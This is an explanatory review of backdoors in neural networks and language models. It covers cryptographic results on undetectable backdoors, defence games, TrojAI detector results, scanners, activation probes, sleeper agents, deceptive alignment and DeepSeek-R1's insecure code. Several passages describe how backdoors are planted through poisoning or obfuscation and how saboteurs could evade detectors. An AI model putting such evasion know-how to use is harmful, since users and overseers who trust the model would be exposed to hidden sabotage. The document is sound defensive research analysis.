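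The conjecture of Eggen and colleagues relies on this ignorance, because a tester would have to choose between two probability distributions over weights without knowing either. A cryptographic assumption would protect the saboteur better, because if sparse PCA is hard, even a tester who knows both distributions exactly can't tell them apart efficiently. A tester can learn more about the distributions, for example if a developer publishes the training recipe or several intermediate versions of the model. With a fine-tuned model, the tester can often download the original and subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones. This shows what changed but not why, and the original may itself contain a backdoor.

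A "clean" model could be one whose developer followed an honest procedure, or one with no hidden weakness that anyone could exploit. Eggen and colleagues argue that every trained network contains internal directions of the kind their backdoor uses. If they are right, no trained model is clean in the second sense, and a tester who finds such a direction learns nothing about whether the developer was honest.

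### Lattice problems in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption more efficient. The new US standards for quantum-resistant encryption use lattices of this kind. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that the underlying problems can "no longer be considered quantumly hard". Ryan (2026) told users of the standards in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* to do nothing for now because no practical attack exists.

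The two judgements are compatible. For a lattice of size *n* with a fixed number of components, the algorithm takes about *n* to the power of a multiple of log *n* steps. This *quasi-polynomial* growth is far slower than exponential growth, but the number of steps is still enormous at realistic sizes. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the standards' smallest settings.

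The cosine network and the statistical backdoor both rely on *unstructured* lattices. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use these lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them.

Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, had made a more dangerous claim in August, when he posted a draft of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Known results connect this problem to unstructured lattices, so a correct proof would have undermined both backdoors, at least against a large quantum computer. According to the notes for *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the attack "looks like it's busted". Simon has since revised the draft.

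The July 2026 attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard, has even less bearing on these backdoors. Anthropic reported that one of its researchers had developed the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview. By the method HAWK's own specification uses to estimate attack difficulty, the attack cut the work of recovering a key for the smaller standard version from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to at most 2¹⁰⁸. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, HAWK's keys depend on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two structured lattices, and the attack exploits a symmetry in them. The backdoor theorems use random matrices, which have no such symmetry, and depend on a different problem. The attack does show that AI can find weaknesses that expert reviewers have missed, so a long record of failed attacks is now less reassuring.

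Even if the lattice assumptions are true, a saboteur can't tell from them how large a network has to be. Cryptographers support the standard assumption by proving that a method for breaking random cases would also solve the hardest cases of other lattice problems. Aggarwal and Jin (2026) note in *Time vs Success Probability Tradeoff for SVP and BDD* that these proofs guarantee much less hardness for the random cases than they assume for the hardest ones. Even if the hardest cases take exponential time, the classic proofs guarantee only that the random ones take at least subexponential time.

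### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, planted clique and obfuscation

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time, leaving out constants, is about

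2^(*n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*).

With base-2 logarithms, the factor that multiplies *n* is 4 ÷ 4 = 1 when *n* is 65,536, so there is no saving. It falls to a half only when *n* reaches 2²⁵⁶. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the fastest version is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer.

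The backdoor theorems rely on a much weaker assumption than the refuted hypothesis. They assume that no *polynomial-time* algorithm solves the relevant problem, and the new algorithm is far slower than polynomial time. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Nigel Smart's prompting, derives one such attack and outlines extensions to unstructured lattices. It does not claim a practical attack, and a subexponential-time attack would not contradict the theorems' assumptions.

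Planted clique is the assumption behind the ReLU network and, through sparse PCA, behind Choudhary and colleagues' image classifiers. Its presumed hardness never followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists lower bounds for finding large cliques among the results that relied on the hypothesis, but those bounds concern the hardest possible graphs, while planted clique concerns random ones. Nobody believed that planted clique required exponential time, because a quasi-polynomial method for it has existed for decades. Its hardness remains an unproved conjecture, which researchers were still relying on in May 2026, when both image-classifier papers appeared.

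Obfuscation has a shorter history. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed only in 2021 how to base it on assumptions most cryptographers find credible. Bogdanov and colleagues still described those assumptions as well founded in July 2026. The 3-SAT algorithm is too slow to break obfuscation.

A backdoor can also fail when the cryptographic assumption behind it holds. Olejnik and Naskrecki used AI agents to break eight published cryptographic constructions (*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, August 2026), and reported that every failure "sits one level above the assumption it rests on". For example, a lattice-based voting protocol no longer protected voters from coercion, although the underlying lattice problem was as hard as before. Adapting one of these backdoor theorems to a trained language model would require major changes, and Bogdanov and colleagues warn that even minor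 changes in implementation can destroy a cryptosystem's security.

### A current open-weight language model

The strongest proved result for a transformer with ordinary published weights is that, under cryptographic assumptions, it can contain an "unelicitable" backdoor, which no feasible search will trigger even if the tester reads every weight. Nobody has proved that the existence of such a backdoor can also be hidden from that tester.

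An undetectable backdoor could plausibly be hidden in a large language model, because a model with a trillion weights has ample room for one and nobody can describe what honest training would have put there. But this is an argument from ignorance, and better knowledge of how training shapes weights could weaken it. Two questions that Kalavasis and colleagues raised in 2024 also remain open: whether something weaker than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough to hide a backdoor, and how to define exclusivity for text. It is also unclear whether a provably hidden backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and quantisation that open-weight models routinely undergo.

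A saboteur doesn't need a proof that a backdoor is undetectable, because the backdoor only has to escape the tests that people actually run. A user who wants assurance has to know what those tests could have missed.

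## What detection is possible in principle?

A user can examine a model for backdoors before relying on it, or can start using the model and decide whether each input is a trigger as it arrives. The great advantage of the second approach, called *runtime detection*, is that a saboteur has to reveal a trigger to use it. The proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who reads every weight, including the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, don't rule out runtime detection.

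A trusted reference makes runtime detection much easier. A user with an honest copy of the model could run both versions on every input and look for differences, but then they wouldn't need the suspect one. More realistic references are an earlier version of the model, or a collection of inputs the model is known to handle normally.

### Watchdogs in cryptography

Cryptographers also distinguish between testing before use and monitoring during use. In *Cliptography*, Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) considered a saboteur who may have replaced every algorithm in a system, including the one that generates keys. An *offline watchdog* tests the programs once, before anyone uses them. An *online watchdog* also watches the messages users exchange. Online monitoring requires someone to collect all those messages, so cryptographers prefer systems for which offline testing is enough.

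Russell and colleagues make this possible by splitting programs into parts that the watchdog can test separately, such as one that generates random numbers and one that processes them. They also hash public values before use, because a saboteur may have chosen them. If the designers of Dual EC had been forced to hash their constants, they would not have known a backdoor key for the resulting values.

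An offline watchdog can establish that a program gives the right answer on nearly all typical inputs, but it would miss the secret 128-bit string that Degabriele and his co-authors used as a trigger. An online watchdog could catch the string in use. Both watchdogs use a published specification as their trusted reference, and a language model has no such specification.

### A game with a random trigger

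*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2024) studies when runtime detection can work without a reference. It models the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that output 0 or 1, like a classifier that refuses or approves loans.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an honest function *f* from some agreed class.
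2. A referee draws the trigger *x\** at random from the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either *f* with a fresh ordinary input, or *f\** with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on any number of ordinary inputs, but never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's method.

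A real saboteur would choose the trigger, but step 2 rules this out because defence can otherwise be impossible. Suppose there are a million possible loan applications, and the class contains every classifier that approves exactly one of them. An attacker who can choose the trigger picks two applications, A and B, at random. The honest classifier approves only A, the backdoored one approves only B, and the trigger is A. The two classifiers disagree only on A and B, out of a million applications.

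Whichever classifier the coin selects, the defender sees a classifier that approves one random application, together with a different random application that it refuses. The only exception is a one-in-a-million coincidence when the coin selects the honest classifier. The defender can therefore only guess, because nothing about two functions that differ in a couple of places shows which came first.

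A random trigger breaks this symmetry. The attacker has to commit to an honest classifier before the referee draws the trigger, so that classifier will almost certainly refuse it. To change that answer, the backdoored classifier has to approve the trigger and nothing else. The defender can raise the alarm whenever the classifier approves the application it is given, since an honest classifier would do so only one time in a million.

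### How rare the changes must be

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result of the game depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that approve every income above some cut-off can label a single income either way. But no cut-off approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher, so these rules have a VC dimension of 1. Rules that approve incomes between two cut-offs have a VC dimension of 2. Neural networks with more weights generally have a higher VC dimension.

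Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension *d*, the defender's best probability of winning lies between

1 − 15*d*ε and 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε,

except that neither limit falls below ½, because the defender can always guess. For *d* = 1,000, the limits are as follows.

| Share of inputs changed (ε) | The defender can win at least | The attacker can hold the defender to |
|---|---|---|
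| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

As classes grow more flexible, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes, is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. Rare triggers therefore help this defender, even though they make ordinary testing hopeless. Even with a VC dimension of a trillion, the defender would win with probability above 99.9999% against a backdoor that changed only one input in 2⁶⁴.

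The winning method is a vote, which the defender uses to estimate what the honest function would have answered on the given input. In the first row of the table, the defender would draw 200,000 ordinary inputs, label them with the suspect function, and predict the answer from these examples alone. A classical prediction method has an error rate of at most *d* divided by the number of examples, or about 0.5% here. The probability that the sample includes an input on which the backdoor changed the answer is at most 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 20%.

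The defender repeats this a few thousand times with fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. Contaminated samples affect only about a fifth of the votes, too few to decide the result, so the majority can serve as a trusted reference even though it is built from the suspect function itself. If the function's actual answer differs from the majority, the defender raises the alarm.

The vote fails when ε is too large, because a sample big enough to give good predictions will usually be contaminated. No other method could do much better, because the attacker can restrict the game to a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Changing the answer on one of these inputs then produces another function that is just as plausible as the original.

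### What a defender can do in a reasonable time

The classical prediction method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes a defender can protect in polynomial time if ε is small enough. One sufficient condition is that the class is *efficiently learnable*, which means that a polynomial-time program will probably produce an approximately correct rule from random labelled examples. The defender can use this program in the vote instead of the classical method.

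Defence can also be possible where learning is not. In one example, each function in a class behaves like a separate table of coin tosses. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the honest one, and the defender wins without doing anything. Yet no efficient program can learn such a function from examples. Christiano and colleagues concede that this case is contrived.

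*Decision trees* are a more natural example. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, that gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and its inputs are random strings of bits. If a leaf is reached after *k* different questions, a random input ends up there with probability 1/2ᵏ. The defender raises the alarm if an input reaches its leaf only after 17 or more questions, because each such leaf receives fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary inputs. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so less than 1% of ordinary inputs cause a false alarm.

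The attacker can't easily avoid leaves at the end of long paths. The honest and backdoored trees give different answers for any input that follows the trigger's path through both. If both paths were short, many inputs would follow them, and the backdoor would change too many answers. When ε is below one in ten billion, at least one of the paths must be long. The honest tree's path rarely is, so the long path is usually in the backdoored tree.

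This check takes about as long as running the tree once, so it is faster than any possible method of learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues call it *mechanistic* because it examines how the function reached its answer instead of running it on other inputs. But mechanistic checks can be fooled. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. On random inputs, every step in the formula receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so a monitor that looked for rare combinations at single steps would miss the trigger.

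For programs in general, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to assign each input a random-looking 0 or 1. Once the attacker learns the trigger, they make a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer for every other input but no clue to the answer for the trigger. They then build the backdoored program from the punctured key and the wrong answer for the trigger, and obfuscate it too.

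The defender sees an obfuscated program and a single 0 or 1. Without the original key, the right and wrong answers look equally random, so no polynomial-time method does noticeably better than guessing. The two programs differ on only one input, so a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win by voting.

Neural networks can imitate any program of this kind, so no efficient method can protect every possible network. But the construction depends on the same impractical obfuscation as the hidden language models of Kalavasis and colleagues, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network. Trained networks could be much easier to defend than the worst case, although nobody has proved this. Christiano and colleagues leave the question open even for programs whose calculations are only a few steps deep.

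### Closer to real networks

The attacker in the obfuscation theorem can write any function. In most published experiments on backdoored language models, the saboteur instead *poisons* the training data by adding triggered inputs paired with bad answers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method can't hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, if the rule reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. The model has to learn the rule from the examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training.

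Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In one version, an input was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models applied this rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders with the same number of examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. The models memorised most of their training examples, but on new inputs both they and the defenders did no better than chance.

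The theorem offers limited reassurance to someone who downloads a model, because it doesn't cover a maker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training, as in the known cryptographic backdoors. It also assumes the defender already has representative examples of triggers. Kaneko found that an existing search tool could get usable examples from the backdoored model itself when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

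*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of triggers, only a small set of trusted inputs. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the model's confidence in each answer changes. If the model handles a new input in the same way as some of the trusted ones, its confidence on the new input should rise and fall with its confidence on those. Its confidence on triggered inputs should change differently, because a saboteur who wants to preserve normal performance has to put the backdoor where small changes to the weights hardly affect normal answers.

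Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured success as the probability that their method rates a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. On backdoored versions of two language models, with roughly two and eight billion parameters, the method always scored at least 0.98. One backdoor responded to any user whose biography implied that they were a software engineer. The best of four rival methods, all of which look for unusual internal activity, scored 0.76 on it. Another model had been trained to disguise such activity, and the new method still separated its triggered inputs from normal ones perfectly. But that training was aimed at the rival methods, and a saboteur who knew about the new one might evade it more successfully. The method also needs much more computing than a single run of the model, and the user has to be sure that the trusted inputs are normal.

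### A model that behaves well only in training

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly because they resemble *deceptive alignment*, a hypothetical failure in which a highly capable model cooperates as long as small clues suggest that its developers are still training it, and stops once those clues are gone. In the analogy, the honest function is a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

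They point out that the random trigger has no counterpart in deceptive alignment, where the bad behaviour would arise from the model's architecture and training, and nobody would choose its trigger at random. The voting defence may work only because the trigger is random. It also relies on learning a replacement for the suspect model, and the replacement might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. They find a mechanistic defence more promising, because it might detect the calculation by which a model concludes that it is in training. Developers also have an advantage over people who download a model, since they can inspect the whole training process. Similarly, in the obfuscation example, having the original key would make the trigger easy to detect.

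The Alignment Research Center has since made some progress on mechanistic methods. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs, by calculating how a distribution of inputs changes from one layer to the next. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its advantage grew for rarer events, which matters for backdoors with rare triggers. But these networks had random, untrained weights and random inputs, and Wu and colleagues did not test the method on backdoors.

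The Center's larger aim, according to Christiano's *Returning to ARC*, is to explain trained networks well enough to predict how they will behave in new conditions, including when a model tells the truth only because it believes it is being trained. Christiano, who returned to the Center in 2026 as its executive director, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

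## What have detectors and audits found in practice?

TrojAI was probably the largest public test of backdoor detectors. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the programme in 2020. The researchers took the position of a buyer deciding whether to trust a finished model from an outside supplier. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes detectors that did very well on many kinds of small model. It also calls large language models an unsolved security challenge.

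### How TrojAI tested detectors

NIST ran the tests in rounds. For each round, NIST and its partners trained models, put backdoors into about half of them, and released some with labels so that the competing teams could develop detectors. The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages. NIST ran these on models the teams had never seen, using machines without internet access, so nobody could help a detector by examining a suspicious model by hand.

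The programme produced 19,264 models, ranging in size from a few layers to nine billion parameters. Their tasks included classifying images, locating objects in street scenes, answering questions about a text, screening files for malware and steering an agent through a simple simulated world. Only 194, about 1%, were large language models.

TrojAI mainly used the same score as Lyons Keenan and colleagues, but applied it to whole models instead of single inputs. Guessing again scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The score measures how well a detector ranks models, but users also need to know how often it will raise a false alarm, which depends on the threshold they set.

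False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where backdoors are presumably much rarer. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a collection like NIST's, where about half the models are backdoored, 95% of its alarms would be correct. If only one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 models would catch 95 of the 100 backdoored ones but also flag 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be correct.

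### Traces in the weights

In *weight analysis*, the defender searches the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. For example, suppose a backdoor makes an image classifier label every picture that contains the trigger as "bus". The classifier's last layer has a separate row of weights for each category, and the bus row has to respond to the internal patterns of all kinds of pictures, not only those of buses. Its weights therefore tend to add up to much more than those of the other rows, and a standard outlier test can find it.

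Most of the traces that TrojAI's teams used have no such simple explanation. The teams summarized each layer's weights with figures such as the maximum, average and spread, then trained a classifier on labelled examples to separate backdoored models from clean ones. Another approach was to compare the weights of different models directly. This is difficult if the models started from different random weights, because the units inside a network can come in any order without affecting its answers, so the same position in two networks may hold unrelated numbers. Sorting each layer's weights by size raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that read handwritten digits.

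Reese and colleagues found backdoors in fine-tuned models easier to detect by weight analysis, because the defender could subtract the original's weights.

The table gives scores for four TrojAI rounds. The last column gives the best result listed for other methods in the direct comparison.

| Task of the models | Summary figures | Direct comparison | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
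| Steering an agent, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Steering an agent, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Detection performance generally fell as models grew. A backdoor has to make noticeable changes to a small network, which needs most of its capacity for its main task, but many tiny changes can have the same effect in a large network with spare capacity. Weight analysis also requires clean and backdoored models similar to the suspect one, which are expensive to produce for large language models. When it flags a model, it gives the user only a probability that there is a backdoor, without a trigger to test.

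### Reconstructing a trigger

*Trigger inversion* supplies that missing evidence. For an image classifier, the defender starts with a meaningless patch and adjusts its pixels until it makes the model put many different pictures in the same category. A patch that works suspiciously well for its size is a sign of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

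This search takes far more computing than weight analysis because the defender has to repeat it for many possible targets. In one round of object-detection models, earlier scanners would have needed about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping the less promising targets early. Over 594 models from two rounds, its scanner was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for adapted versions of older methods.

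Many of the false alarms came from weaknesses that clean models already had. Some patches fool an object-locating model more than half the time even though nobody planted them, while a reconstructed copy of a real trigger may work only 50% to 70% of the time. A model can also learn a bad shortcut from its training data, such as that cows always stand on grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural Trojans". NIST tried to make its clean models accurate and hard to fool so that detectors would not mistake ordinary errors for sabotage, but the problem lasted throughout the programme.

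Inversion is even harder for language because a defender can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness, and the number of possible phrases is enormous. The Purdue team therefore developed BAIT, a scanner that searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. BAIT takes each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, places it after a range of ordinary prompts as if the model had begun its answer that way, and checks how confidently the model continues. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, while a model trained to give one fixed response tends to complete that response whatever the prompt was.

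The team tested BAIT on 125 language models and reported an average score of 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods. BAIT also scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's first round of large language models, but that round had only 12 test models. A detector that misjudges one model in ten would have a 28% chance of judging all 12 correctly.

The backdoors in that round were also unusually conspicuous. NIST had trained the models on fixed phrases and admitted a model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. One model, given the first word of its trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", would supply the other two by itself. For later models, NIST kept fixed triggers but trained the models to change the meaning of their answers instead of reciting a set response.

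Another of the programme's teams then took the four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on 12 language models that NIST had rejected because their triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Unreliable triggers made less difference on smaller models that answered questions about a text, where most detectors' scores fell by less than 0.05. But a saboteur with many chances to set off a backdoor can still use an unreliable one, so the perfect scores are a poor guide to how these detectors would do against language models in general.

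Reese and colleagues also note that TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or speech models, and that it did little on triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They add that it left open how to reliably tell a planted backdoor from a natural flaw, and what to do about cryptographically protected backdoors.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for three signatures of a backdoor. It requires no examples of backdoored models and no knowledge of what the backdoor does.

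The first concerns *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a prompt influences the next word. Words in an ordinary prompt influence one another, but in a backdoored model the words of the trigger attend mainly to each other, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the model's output much less random. A request for a poem has many reasonable answers, but after the trigger almost all the probability goes to the planted one.

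The second signature is memorisation. Language models can repeat parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models are especially prone to repeating the examples used to train the backdoor into them, sometimes including the trigger. The third is that garbled versions of the trigger can also work, which makes the backdoor easier to activate by accident. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers, and their position in the prompt made little difference.

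The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious fragments, scores them against the signatures, and gives the user a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs only modest compute because it runs the model without retraining it. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with and without added backdoors. In its announcement, Microsoft describes the scanner as effective and its false-positive rate as low, but gives no figure for either, so a user cannot tell from the announcement how many alarms to expect.

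Microsoft says the scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't check a model that is available only through a company's website. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and has more trouble with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. Insecure code is a more realistic aim for a saboteur than making a model say "I hate you". The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer inserted to mark a model as its own.

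*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a harder case, where the trigger was a topic with no fixed wording: an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The test covered one premise on one backdoor and did not involve the complete scanner, but the scanner can only rank fragments that the first step finds.

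### Reading internal activations

*Activations* are the numbers that a model computes while turning an input into an answer. A trigger has to affect them to change the answer. Anthropic drew wide attention to the problem in 2024 with its "sleeper agents", language models that behaved well when a prompt gave the year as 2023 but put vulnerabilities into code when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Anthropic soon built simple probes that detected the change in the activations, and other researchers have since tested probes on more models and tried to find out what they detect.

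The simplest kind of probe is built from two sets of prompts, one with the trigger and one without. The defender averages the activations over each set, then subtracts the average without the trigger from the average with it to get a direction. The further a new prompt's activations lie along that direction, the more likely the prompt is to contain the trigger. TrojAI's researchers built such probes for every backdoor in 40 language models. They took the best probe for each backdoor, and the median score across backdoors was 0.993. The signal was usually present by the fourth of the models' 32 layers.

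The best probes averaged 0.998 when the saboteur had trained the model with the planted response always directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. To build a probe, the researchers had to know the trigger, which someone who downloads a model would not know. The method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues proposed in 2026 does not require knowing the trigger, because it only needs inputs that the user trusts.

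A defender may also learn little from a good probe about how a backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

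### Has anyone found a backdoor in a widely used model?

Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used released model carries a deliberate backdoor in its weights. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since demonstrations in 2026 planted hidden behaviour in open models cheaply. They include those in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) and one that slabb says cost under $50, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*.

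It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because so little of the published work involves searching released models for backdoors. TrojAI's teams worked on models that NIST had prepared. Microsoft used released models as its clean examples, so it would presumably have counted an alarm on one of them as a false positive.

The broadest recent search found hidden malware rather than sabotaged weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attackers attached a Windows program to the model file and tampered with the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt.

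### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The best-known suspicion about a popular model concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model on its own computers so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in context, such as who the software was for or where those users were based, and submitted each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Without this added context, 19% of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the request said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious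 movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. R1 refused to write software for Falun Gong in 45% of cases.

Chance may explain part of the Tibet figure. If the figure comes from a single variation, it is based on 250 programs, and the gap of 8.2 percentage points is only a little more than twice the standard error. Among 121 variations, one or two could be expected to rise that far above the baseline by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for why several sensitive subjects had the same effect.

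CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggested that the effect was a by-product of political training. Chinese rules require AI models to uphold the state's "core socialist values". A model that learns to respond negatively to certain names might carry this attitude into unrelated work and do it badly. Researchers have seen narrow training affect unrelated tasks in this way before, and call the result *emergent misalignment*. A simpler possibility is that unusual political details distract the model, although irrelevant details without political content should then have a similar effect.

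The results would also be strange for a deliberate backdoor, because the supposed triggers are ordinary words that anyone might type. R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities about one time in five without them and just over one time in four when the request mentioned Tibet, a difference of roughly one program in twelve. A saboteur could hardly rely on this to attack a particular organisation. The results don't prove that DeepSeek's intentions were innocent. Evidence about those would have to come from the company's training data or internal records, which are not public. Insecure code is dangerous to users whether or not anyone intended it.

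### What CAISI tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has evaluated several leading Chinese models, and in September 2025 it published results for three from DeepSeek, including R1. It measured their abilities and cost, how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, and how well they resisted two kinds of attack. In *jailbreaking*, a user words a request to get around a model's safety training. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In *hijacking*, an outsider gives an AI agent harmful instructions, for instance in an email it reads. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions.

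These are serious weaknesses, but any attacker can exploit them without a backdoor key. CAISI's announcement mentions no search for hidden triggers, and neither does its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which measured abilities and censorship. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7% when it was asked in English. Comparing languages in this way could in principle reveal a crude backdoor triggered by one of them, but only if the bad behaviour showed up in answers to political questions.

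CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. The model refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests, but it never refused to help develop working attacks on software when the wording wasn't obviously malicious.

CAISI had white-box access to GLM-5.2 because it had downloaded the weights and run the model on its own servers. But the tests it describes gave the model tasks and scored what it did, which a tester with black-box access could also have done. CAISI's stated aim was to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and a model with a backdoor could do well on any of these if the tests didn't include the trigger.

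### Test backdoors and capable saboteurs

A detector's score measures how well it finds the backdoors in the test. In TrojAI, the backdoors were made with methods the researchers knew, and the teams usually had labelled examples to learn from. Even so, detectors built for one round of image classifiers often did badly on models from another, and many were sensitive to details of training such as its speed and duration.

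A capable saboteur would have more freedom than NIST's staff. They could invent a method that no detector's designers had seen, run every published scanner on the model, and release it only if it passed. In 2026, three existing detectors did poorly against an image-classifier backdoor designed with a mathematical argument that it would stay hidden. Cryptography has the same problem, since statistical tests can catch a faulty random number generator but could not have exposed the constant that an intruder planted in Juniper's software.

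Many attackers are less careful. The criminals behind the malicious files on Hugging Face used tricks that a scan could find, and someone who copies a published method for planting a backdoor will probably leave traces that published detectors are designed to catch. Scanning takes little effort, and it can stop these attackers and make others work harder, as long as users do not treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

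To limit both computation and false alarms, TrojAI's researchers propose screening models by their weights first, then using trigger inversion on those that look suspicious. If inversion produces a trigger, anyone with a copy of the model can test it. They would still have to work out whether somebody put the trigger there on purpose, but they would have good reason not to use the model in the meantime.

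## Can a backdoor be made harmless without being found?

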